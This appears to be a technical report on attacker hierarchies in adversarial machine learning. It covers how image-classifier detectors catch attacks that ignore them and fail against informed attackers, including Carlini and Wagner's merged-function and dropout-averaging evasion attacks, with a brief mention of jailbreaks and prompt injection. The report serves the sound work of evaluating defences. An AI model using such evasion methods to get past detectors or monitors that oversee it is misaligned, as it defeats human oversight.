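# Threat-model hierarchies in adversarial machine learning: what defeating a weak attacker shows about stronger ones

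## Attackers, defences and the question of what a passed test shows

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004 and to spam filters, which a sender could get past by changing a few words while leaving the message readable. From about 2014 researchers turned to the deep neural networks that recognise images, and more recently to the large language models behind chatbots.

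Anyone who proposes a defence has to say which attackers it should stop. Researchers commonly do this with a threat-model hierarchy, which ranks attackers by what they know, from one who is unaware that a defence exists to one who has a complete copy of it. Defences that stop the weakest attackers are fairly easy to find, but defences that stop the strongest are rare, so it matters a good deal whether stopping a weak attacker is evidence that a defence would stop a stronger one.

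### One altered photograph

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the image classifier GoogLeNet a photograph of a panda, and it returned the label "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values by 0.007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the network labelled the second "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The second picture is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has designed to make a model go wrong.

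The shifts were not random. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the network's parameters (the numbers that training has set) and $J(\theta,x,y)$ for the error that training tries to make small. The change to the image is then

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it increases the error. The recipe moves every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction does. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, $n$ such changes shift the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers; if the average weight were 0.01, invisible changes of 0.007 would move the total by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels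 itself out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. (Note that $\theta$ appears in the formula. An attacker who lacks the parameters cannot evaluate it directly, which is one reason why knowledge matters so much in this field.)

A defender can either try to make the classifier return "panda" for the altered picture too, or add a detector, a component that flags the picture as malicious so that the system can refuse it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner say researchers turned to detection after most attempts at correct classification had failed. The attacker must then fool the classifier and also get past the detector. A detector that flags every input catches every attack, so its catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent inputs that it flags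 by mistake. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a language model produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from what its user wanted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as further cases of the same problem as the altered panda image.

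### Stating who the attacker is

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge under which a defence is supposed to hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard it as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Some attackers will accept any wrong label, while others want a particular one. A virus writer, for example, wants a malicious file to be classified as harmless and gains nothing if a harmless file is classified as malicious.

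An attacker's capabilities need a limit, because an attacker who could rewrite the model's parameters or replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon would defeat any defence. For images, the usual limit is on how far the altered input $x'$ can be from the original $x$, so that $D(x,x')\le\epsilon$, where $D$ might be the largest change to any single pixel. Other domains have different limits. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker can add content to these files but cannot feasibly remove any.

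With goal and capability fixed, there is an exact quantity that an evaluation is trying to find. Carlini and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the model and $L$ the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's answer. This is the adversarial risk: the average loss when the attacker picks the worst permitted version of every input. For a neural network of any size the maximum is usually too expensive to compute. Evaluators therefore run attacks, which search for bad inputs, and report the worst that they found.

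An attacker is defined by everything a given threat model permits, whereas an attack is one procedure that such an attacker might run. When an attack fails, the attacker may still have another that works.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A better attack can only lower it, so any measured value is an upper bound on the true one. The measured value also depends on how evaluators combine attacks. Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly, one attack fools it on 30 of them, and a second attack fools it on a different 30. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can use whichever one works on a given image leaves 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image figure.

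Attack success rate instead measures how often the attacker succeeds, but papers use different denominators. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests and succeeds exactly once on 60 of them and never on the rest, the success rate is 6% of attempts or 60% of requests.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers are customarily ranked by how much they know about the classifier. Biggio and colleagues defined two levels in their 2013 paper. Their perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier's features, its type and the trained model. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type but has neither the trained model nor its training data. Both try to change a malicious file, within the permitted distance, to make the classifier's score for "malicious" as low as possible. The perfect-knowledge attacker minimises that score directly. The limited-knowledge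 attacker collects similar data, trains a stand-in classifier on it (using the real classifier's labels, if available) and minimises the stand-in's score instead.

Carlini and Wagner adapted the scheme to detectors, using three levels of attacker. They credit all three to Biggio and colleagues, but the 2013 paper does not include the lowest, an attacker unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner call this the zero-knowledge attacker, a name unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. Their three attackers differ as follows.

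| Attacker | Classifier's parameters | Which detector is in use, and how its makers trained it | Detector's trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limited-knowledge | Known, if classifier and detector are separate models | Known | Unknown |
| Perfect-knowledge | Known | Known | Known |

In the top row and the rest of this report, "zero-knowledge" has Carlini and Wagner's meaning. The attacker may know every parameter of the classifier and is ignorant only of the defence. Biggio and Roli use the term for nearly the opposite, an attacker who doesn't know the system's internals but can send it inputs and see its outputs. If the system includes a defence, those outputs carry information about it. Biggio and Roli also doubt that such an attacker's knowledge is ever really zero, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that it works from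 pixels and has a fair idea of what pictures it was trained on.

A second set of terms describes the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, such as the one used to get the panda classified as a gibbon. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, according to whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores or only its final answer. The scores can show that a failed attempt came close, but an attacker can learn little about this from a bare refusal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adds "gray-box" for everything in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

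Transfer attacks make lack of access to a model less of an obstacle. Adversarial examples that work on one model often work on another, even one with a different design and different training data. An attacker can therefore build a substitute, attack it with full white-box access and use the resulting examples against the real target. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes one way to build a substitute, which is to send the target carefully chosen inputs and train a copy on the labels it returns. Carlini and Wagner simulate a limited-knowledge attacker by training a substitute in the same way as the defended model but on separate data of similar size and quality.

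### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one prepared without regard to the defence under test, such as a file of old jailbreak prompts or a standard attack program run with its default settings. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against that particular defence. Spammers used adaptive attacks long before neural networks were involved. According to Biggio and Roli, when filters began analysing the text of emails, spammers moved the text into attached images. Filter makers responded with text recognition and signatures of known spam images, and the spammers then added random noise to the images.

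Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, reasoning that full knowledge of a system includes knowledge of its defences. It seems better to keep the two ideas separate. A spammer can adapt to a filter by watching which messages arrive, without seeing the filter's code. An evaluator who knows every parameter of a defence can still run an off-the-shelf attack that doesn't use them, so the attack is static even though the stated threat model is perfect knowledge.

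"Adaptive" has a second, unrelated meaning in robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive corrupted data. There, an adversary tampers with the sample an algorithm will learn from. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, call the adversary adaptive if it sees the sample before choosing what to corrupt. In one standard version, it looks at all $n$ data points and then replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of them. An oblivious adversary must instead choose, before the sample is drawn, a distribution that differs from the true one by at most $\eta$. The two differ in their knowledge of the data, but both may know the algorithm completely. The oblivious adversary may even choose its distribution with that algorithm in mind, which would make it adaptive in the security sense.

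The terms "adaptive" and "oblivious" are easy to misread, especially because Carlini and Wagner use "oblivious" for an attacker who does not know of the defence. A reader who saw only the title of Blanc and Valiant's paper could think it proves that knowing the defence makes no difference, which it does not. This report uses "sample-adaptive" and "sample-oblivious" for the statistical meanings, and "adaptive" alone for the security meaning.

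### What a defender may keep secret

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Security therefore has to rest on the key, a small piece of information that the users can change. Cryptographers have long accepted this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers may still keep a design secret, but they must assume that the enemy has it.

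Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They write that a defender may keep a limited amount of information secret but must justify doing so, and that a legitimate secret generally meets two conditions. It must be easy to replace, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who queries the system should learn nothing about the secret from the answers. A defence may draw new random numbers for every input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. But it may not rely on adding the same secret random vector to every output, because anyone who can predict the correct output can subtract it from the observed output to recover the vector.

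A detector's trained parameters are a doubtful case by this standard. The defender can replace them by retraining, which takes some compute, but hiding them achieves little if the attacker can develop attacks well enough on a substitute detector. The detector's existence is a much worse secret to rely on. Once it is known, the defender can't make it secret again, and an attacker may need only a few refused inputs to suspect that something is checking them.

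A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the defence exists. Tests against such attackers are easy to run and common in the literature. If a defence passes one, what does that show about an attacker who does know of it?

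## What makes one attacker stronger than another, and what follows

Early rankings of attackers were informal. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, listed five, "loosely organized by decreasing adversarial strength". The first has the network's parameters and its training data, and the second has only the parameters. The third can gather similar training data, the fourth can submit inputs and see the outputs, and the fifth has only some old input-output pairs. Researchers still rank attackers in much this way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) places each attack on several scales from weakest to strongest, including the attacker's knowledge and position in the system.

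A list like this doesn't settle what a result against one attacker implies about another. For that, "stronger" needs an exact meaning.

### Strength as a larger set of attacks

An attack here is a procedure that takes in whatever the attacker knows and returns an altered input. Let $A_W$ and $A_S$ be the sets of attacks available to attackers $W$ and $S$. Then $S$ is at least as strong as $W$ if both have the same goal, the same budget of permitted changes and the same test of success, and $S$ can run every attack that $W$ can, so that $A_W\subseteq A_S$.

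Those last conditions rule out some comparisons. Suppose a defence's designers claim that it withstands any change with a Euclidean length below 1.5. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone who fools it with changes limited in a different way has learned something useful but hasn't broken the defence, because the designers never claimed it would stop those changes.

Extra knowledge makes an attacker stronger in this sense because it adds possible attacks without removing any. An attacker who knows a detector's parameters can ignore them and run any attack that an unaware attacker could run.

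Now write $s(a,d)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. The defence's exposure to an attacker $T$ is the highest success rate that any of $T$'s attacks achieves:

$$V_T(d)=\max_{a\in A_T} s(a,d).$$

(If the set is infinite there may be no single best attack, and the maximum becomes a least upper bound. Nothing below depends on the difference.) Let $a^*$ be the best attack that $W$ has. If $A_W\subseteq A_S$, then $S$ can run $a^*$ too, so

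$$V_W(d)=s(a^*,d)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A_S}s(a,d)=V_S(d).$$

Exposure therefore cannot fall as the set of attacks grows. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) states that, at the extremes, any system can withstand an adversary who corrupts and observes nothing, and no system can withstand an omnipotent one.

This argument is hard to dispute, but it has two limits. It applies only to a fixed defence, so it doesn't cover a defender who changes the system after learning what the attacker knows. It also concerns the best attack in each set, while evaluators see only the success rates of attacks that somebody ran. Published attacks that use more knowledge sometimes do worse than ones that use less, which can happen when nobody has found the best attack that uses the extra knowledge.

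### Four inferences and the tests that use them

Given a tolerable success rate, say 1%, we can call a defence secure against an attacker if its exposure is at or below that rate, and broken if the exposure is higher. The inequality then settles two of the four inferences someone might want to make.

| What an evaluator has established | What follows |
|---|---|
| The weaker attacker breaks the defence | The stronger attacker breaks it too |
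| The defence is secure against the stronger attacker | It is secure against the weaker one |
| The defence is secure against the weaker attacker | Nothing about the stronger one |
| The stronger attacker breaks the defence | Nothing about the weaker one |

The first two rows are logically equivalent but not equally easy to use. An evaluator can establish a break with one working attack, but establishing security against a strong attacker requires ruling out every attack in a very large set, which takes either a mathematical proof or a good deal of trust in failed attempts.

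All four rows appear in the three-step procedure that Carlini and Wagner used to test ten detectors. The first step is the zero-knowledge test. They use their own strong attack, which searches for a small change that makes the undefended classifier give a chosen wrong label, and check whether the detector flags the resulting images. They write that a detector that fails this test will also fail the other two, which is the first row of the table. Passing it doesn't show that the detector would pass the others, as in the third row, so the second step tests the detector against a perfect-knowledge attacker. They construct a new loss function that is low only when an image both fools the classifier and gets past the detector, then search for images that minimise it.

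Carlini and Wagner run the limited-knowledge test last, building the attack on a substitute detector. They consider this test worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeded, a limited-knowledge attacker could simply use it too. If the perfect-knowledge attack failed, they reason, an attacker with less knowledge would also fail (the second row). But a successful perfect-knowledge attack doesn't show whether a weaker attacker would succeed (the fourth row), so they have to run the experiment.

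The reasoning about a failed perfect-knowledge attack is a little too quick, because the second row requires security against the attacker and only one attack failed. Carlini and Wagner themselves found that the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much more robust than it was. An evaluator who stopped after trying that loss function would wrongly skip the last test.

The ranking also requires the limited-knowledge attacker to know everything the unaware attacker knows. This requirement can fail if the classifier and the detector are a single network, because hiding the detector's parameters also hides the classifier's. In that case, Carlini and Wagner compare two attackers who both lack the parameters, one facing the undefended classifier and the other facing the combined network, to isolate the effect of the defence.

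Later authors turned the same logic into advice. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones "but not the other way around", and that defending against non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient". They reason similarly about capabilities. A model that fails when an attacker may change pixels only slightly will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who may still defeat a model that survives slight changes. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which concerns AI agents that read untrusted emails and files, separates an attacker who knows the agent's tools but not its defence from one who knows the defence. According to the paper, the second setting "governs any robustness claim".

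### A detector with one gap

A small example shows how much the two attackers can differ in strength. Suppose an attacker may make any one of 1,000 changes to an image. Of these, 980 leave the classifier's answer correct and 20 fool it. A standard attack program, started from different random points, finds only 19 of the 20. The defender runs the program many times and uses the results to build a detector that flags those 19 altered images and nothing else. The attacker wins if the classifier gets the image wrong and the detector doesn't flag it.

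An unaware attacker runs the standard program. The detector flags all 19 changes the program might return, so the success rate is 0% however often the attacker tries. An informed attacker looks for a change that fools the classifier and that the detector misses. Exactly one exists, but there are only 1,000 candidates, so the attacker can check them all and the success rate is 100%. The detector therefore provides no protection against an informed attacker, even though it has a catch rate of 100% and no false alarms in a zero-knowledge test.

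The detector removed 19 of the 20 dangerous changes, so someone who picks a change at random now gets through one time in 1,000 instead of one time in 50. But exposure is a maximum, so it stays at 100% until the last dangerous change is gone.

A second defender might have a detector that flags all 20. The standard program also fails against this detector every time, so the test gives the same result for both detectors. Yet an informed attacker always beats the first and never beats the second. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs information about changes that the standard program doesn't find.

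### One procedure is not every unaware attacker

The unaware attacker in the example ran one program. A different program, such as "always make change number 20", could have beaten the detector by luck, without its user knowing the detector was there. If an unaware attacker may run any program that makes no use of the detector, the exposure to the unaware attacker is also 100%. But an unaware attacker has no reason to pick change number 20 over the others.

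One way to capture this is to make the unaware attacker choose before the defender does. Suppose the detector always misses one of the 20 dangerous changes, and chance events during its training determine which one, with each equally likely. An attacker who must choose a change without seeing the outcome gets through at most 5% of the time. An attacker who sees the outcome first always gets through. In general, if $d$ is random,

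$$\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_d\big[s(a,d)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_d\Big[\max_a s(a,d)\Big],$$

because for each particular $d$, no attack chosen in advance can beat the best attack on that $d$. The informed attacker is still at least as strong, and the difference between the two sides is what it is worth to know the defence.

Zero-knowledge tests usually run a single attack procedure, as Carlini and Wagner's did, but changing the procedure can make a large difference. The MagNet defence uses a small network trained to compress and then reconstruct ordinary images. It flags images that reconstruct badly and passes the reconstructions of the rest to the classifier. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) simulated an attacker unaware of MagNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 10% of images from MNIST (handwritten digits)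 and 52% from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

They then tried EAD, a close relative of that attack. It adds a penalty of $\beta$ times the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels. Setting $\beta=0$ gives back the original attack. With $\beta=0.1$, the success rates rose to about 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. Neither attack uses any information about MagNet.

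Some of that difference may come from EAD making larger changes. Its successful digits were on average 2.80 from their originals in Euclidean distance, against 1.48 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that allows larger changes in order to raise the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, and no setting that Lu and colleagues tried on MNIST took the attack's success rate above roughly 10%. A more serious problem is that they couldn't reproduce MagNet's published results and had to train their own copy, which may have been a worse defence than the original.

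Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found something similar for a detector that measures how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it inside the network. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner's attack produced at the lowest confidence setting, but only 43% of those from EAD. Keeping the original attack and raising its confidence setting from 0 to 40 cut the catch rate to 40%, even though the experimenters retrained the detector on examples of the matching kind each time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise reports that high-confidence examples get past this detector when the attacker is "entirely oblivious" to it. (In fairness, the detector's inventors did not intend it as a defence.)

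### Ordering attackers by the information they hold

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) formalize the ranking by knowledge for image classifiers. They represent each thing an attacker might know as an information oracle, which answers queries. One oracle returns the model's parameters, another its scores for a submitted image, and another only the winning label. An oracle can also track, for example, how many queries the attacker has left.

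In its simplest form, their definition is that oracle $O_1$ dominates oracle $O_2$ if there is a function $f$ for which

$$f\big(O_1(x)\big)=O_2(x)\quad\text{for every input }x,$$

and which a computer can evaluate efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Scores dominate labels, for example, because $f$ only has to pick the class with the highest score. A separate rule covers partial information: the exact architecture of a model dominates a list of candidate architectures that contains the right one somewhere. If neither of two oracles dominates the other, an attacker who has both holds a combined oracle that returns both answers.

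If $O_1$ dominates $O_2$, an attacker who holds $O_1$ can apply $f$ to its output and feed the result to any attack that works from the output of $O_2$. The attack will then produce the same altered images. So if the attacker has time to compute $f$, every attack open to the holder of $O_2$ is also open to the holder of $O_1$, and exposure to the holder of $O_1$ is at least as high.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also prove that these relations hold in only one direction. To show that labels don't determine scores, they imagine two models that agree on every image's label but give different scores for one image. Someone who sees only labels cannot tell the models apart, so no function can recover the scores. They argue similarly that scores and architecture together don't always determine the parameters, because for a nonlinear model infinitely many sets of parameters can fit any finite number of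 answers.

An attacker can often recover a model's parameters approximately, and that may be enough, since a transfer attack needs only a substitute that resembles the target. The ordering therefore shows which of two attackers has more information, but not how much more damage the extra information allows.

They draw a Hasse diagram for each of four kinds of information, placing each oracle above the ones it dominates and joining them with lines.

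| Kind of information | At the top | Further down |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Parameters | Scores plus exact architecture, then combinations of scores or labels with exact or candidate architectures |
| Data | The training data, other data from the same source and unrelated data, all together | Every smaller combination of these |
| Training | The exact training procedure | Partial descriptions, such as which loss function it uses |
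| Defence | The method and its parameters | The method alone, then a list of methods that might be in use |

The defence diagram ranks attackers in a single order, and it matches Carlini and Wagner's scheme fairly well. The perfect-knowledge attacker is at the top, the limited-knowledge attacker is one step down, and the zero-knowledge attacker has no defence oracle. The other diagrams branch, so some attackers can't be ranked against each other, such as one who sees only scores and one who knows only the architecture. A full description of an attacker needs a position in all four diagrams.

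Careless comparisons of attackers with different knowledge have misled researchers about which attacks are good. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker could query the target, how detailed the answers were, and the amount and quality of the data the attacker started with. They found that some papers compared a new attack with older ones that had been given less knowledge. In one such case, they gave the older attack some substitute models, and this overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better.

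### Which information seems to matter most

Fenaux and Kerschbaum used their scheme to compare published attacks. They gathered 83 papers, focusing on work from 2022 onwards, and chose 20 for quality and relevance. Their comparisons use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and cover attacks that aim for any wrong label and make changes too small for a person to notice.

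Almost every attack worked on undefended ImageNet models. An attack that saw only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, and attacks with access to the parameters succeeded between 95.6% and 100% of the time. These rates are too close to 100% to show how much the extra knowledge helps. Three transfer attacks, which had the target's training data and training procedure but no access to the target itself, averaged 72%, 80% and 93%. A fourth reached 19% on a single model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum left it out of their analysis.

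They conclude that knowledge of the model matters most, but that knowledge of the data and training can largely make up for its absence. Training data adds little for an attacker who already has the parameters, but it seems to be crucial for a transfer attacker. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, a transfer attack that used the training data succeeded 92.6% of the time, about seven points short of the best white-box attack, while one that used only unrelated data succeeded 47.2% of the time. They also complain that most papers on transfer attacks assume knowledge of the training procedure without listing it in the threat model.

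The evidence that training data is important is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The 47.2% comes from a custom model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call that result unreliable but still use it to support their conclusions.

On defended CIFAR-10 models, a transfer attack had about the same average success rate as two white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters. The transfer attack averaged 42.5% over five models (the paper prints 47.52%, but the five figures it lists average 42.52%), and the white-box attacks averaged 42.1% and 41.7%. The white-box attacks were tested on a different set of models, so the similar averages may not mean that having the parameters gives no advantage. The transfer attack's success rate was 21.6% on the most resistant of its five models.

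A cleaner comparison is between two white-box attacks on the same defended model, which succeeded 21.3% and 47.0% of the time. The more successful attack also used the model's training loss, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap. They think the other attack makes poor use of the information it has. If they are right, the choice of procedure, at nearly the same level of knowledge, changed the success rate more than many of the differences in knowledge did. Published success rates depend on the attack designer's skill as well as the attacker's knowledge, and each is only a lower bound on the model's exposure.

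The survey has other problems, most of which it acknowledges. One attack could change each pixel value by up to 10/256, another by up to 8/256, and a third could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely. Several papers don't report how often the model errs without an attack, and only one tested defended models on ImageNet. Most importantly for detectors, none of the 83 papers used any information about the defence, so the survey doesn't measure what an attacker gains by knowing that a detector is there or how it works.

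## Detectors that catch an unaware attacker and miss an informed one

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner ran their three tests on ten detectors for image classifiers. The detectors came from the first seven papers on the subject, and several had looked almost perfect against simple attacks such as the one that turned the panda into a gibbon. Six of them did much worse than their designers had reported once Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, even though that attack took no account of the detector. All ten failed against an informed attacker. Five gave no extra protection at all, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. (Seven of the ten had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to build their own copies, which may have been worse than the originals.)

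### Attacking the classifier and the detector as one function

Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended classifier searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, and $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second term falls until $t$ outscores every other class by a margin $\kappa$, the confidence setting that Lu and colleagues varied. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the program finds a good value by trial and error.

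This search looks for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on distance. Some change nearly always works, so the size of the change is more informative than the success rate. Carlini and Wagner report the mean distortion, the average Euclidean distance between the altered images and their originals when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

To attack a classifier and a detector together, they merge the two into a single classifier with an extra class for "malicious". Let $Z_F$ be the classifier's scores for its $N$ ordinary classes, and let $Z_D$ be the detector's score, which is positive for images that it flags. The merged function is

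$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i\le N,\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10, for the digit 3. A detector score of 0.2 gives the malicious class 12, so $G$ labels the image malicious, while a detector score of −0.2 gives that class 8, so $G$ labels the image 3. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, $G$ returns an ordinary label only for images that the detector lets through. The attacker can therefore run the original search on $G$, aim for a wrong ordinary label, and get images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

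Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is close to linear. Many simpler ways to combine two scores produce a loss that varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of $c$ works throughout.

### Three detectors at each level of knowledge

Grosse and colleagues build a detector by giving a classifier an extra class for adversarial images. They train a classifier on the ten digits of MNIST, attack it, label the resulting images as an eleventh class, and train a new network on the original and altered images together. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the old classifier, as an attacker unaware of the new network would. The new network flagged 98.5% of the altered images and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% fooled it.

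They then ran the same attack directly on the new network, and it succeeded every time. The mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. If the distortion were spread evenly over an MNIST image, each pixel would change by about 21 brightness levels out of 255 instead of 19.

For the limited-knowledge test, the attacker's substitute and the defender's network each learned from half of the training images. Attacks on the substitute fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3. Without the detector, the same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.1. Not having the parameters more than doubled the distortion the attacker needed, but the detector accounted for almost none of that increase.

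Metzen and colleagues' detector is a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against their own attack, still unaware of the detector, the best copy they could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images. They found the detector very hard to train, so the original may have done somewhat better. An informed attack on the merged function defeated it completely, with mean distortion rising from 0.169 to 0.227. Examples built on a substitute detector worked 84% of the time, or 98% with a higher confidence setting and 28% more distortion. (They give these last figures for MNIST, although the detector's designers made claims only for CIFAR-10.)

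Feinman and colleagues' detector uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it runs. It runs the network $L$ times on the same image, gets class probabilities $F_1(x),\dots,F_L(x)$, and measures how much they disagree:

$$U(x)=\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2-\Big\|\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2.$$

$U(x)$ is zero if every run gives the same answer. The detector flags an image when $U(x)$ is above a threshold, in the hope that a natural image will keep its label whichever units are off and an adversarial one won't. It caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Against Carlini and Wagner's unaware attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and, surprisingly, 95% on CIFAR-10.

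The first informed attack put $U$ into the merged function in place of $Z_D$, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The attack failed because of its search method. Since $U$ depends on probabilities instead of raw scores, no value of $c$ worked well, and the gradients were little use even though many images could fool the system. This problem is known as gradient masking.

Carlini and Wagner then dropped the merged function. They drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimised the ordinary attack loss averaged over them. If every version gives the same wrong label, a fresh random version probably will too, and $U$ will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The adversarial examples it produced also fooled a network trained on different data 90% of the time, which rose to 98% with 15% more distortion.

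### What the detectors had learned

Grosse's and Metzen's detectors both learned to distinguish natural images from images produced by an attack program. Training favours any feature that separates the two sets. Other images that fool the classifier may lack that feature, and the training data provides no way to check whether they do.

Such a detector can also catch attacks closely related to the one it was trained on. When Carlini and Wagner trained Grosse's detector on images from an attack that accepts any wrong label, it also caught images from an attack that aims for a particular one. But in these experiments, an informed attacker could always find nearby images that the detector had not learned to recognise.

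The clearest example is a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that uses principal component analysis instead of a second network. This analysis rewrites each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least by how much natural images vary along them. The last patterns contributed much more to adversarial digits than to natural ones. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this difference and looked for its cause. MNIST digits are centered in their frames, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of those pixels. A typical attack program doesn't treat them differently from other pixels and makes some of them slightly positive.

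The detector was picking up changes that attacks made in the blank margins of MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner saw no difference between natural and adversarial images. On MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by restricting the changes to the earlier principal components.

Other traces come from where an attack stops. At its lowest confidence setting, Carlini and Wagner's attack stops as soon as the wrong label is barely ahead, so a slight disturbance often restores the right one. Li and Li proposed blurring each image before classifying it, which corrected 80% of these examples. An attacker can make images that survive the blur by raising the confidence setting, but this triples the distortion. An informed attacker needs no extra distortion, because a blur followed by a network is a slightly longer network, and the usual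 attack works on it.

Carlini and Wagner conclude from these results that no known property separates adversarial images from natural ones. Ten failed detectors can't show that no such property exists, but they are good evidence that catching one attack program's output is a poor way to find one.

### Which detectors made attacks more expensive

Several of the detectors still hindered informed attackers by forcing them to make larger changes, and a few forced much larger ones.

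| Detector | Images | Unaware attacks stopped | Mean distortion of informed attack, without and with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05, 2.26 |
| Gong, separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Metzen, inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Feinman, density | MNIST | Most, but no rate given | 2.05, 3.81 |
| Feinman, dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05, 3.68 |
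| Feinman, dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2, 1.1 |
| Li and Li, blur | MNIST | 80% | No increase |

The density detector flags an image if its features in the network's last hidden layer are unlike those of training images with the same label. On MNIST, it nearly doubled the distortion an attack needed, to a level at which Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an unaware attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images had features more typical of their new class than the original images' features were of their old one.

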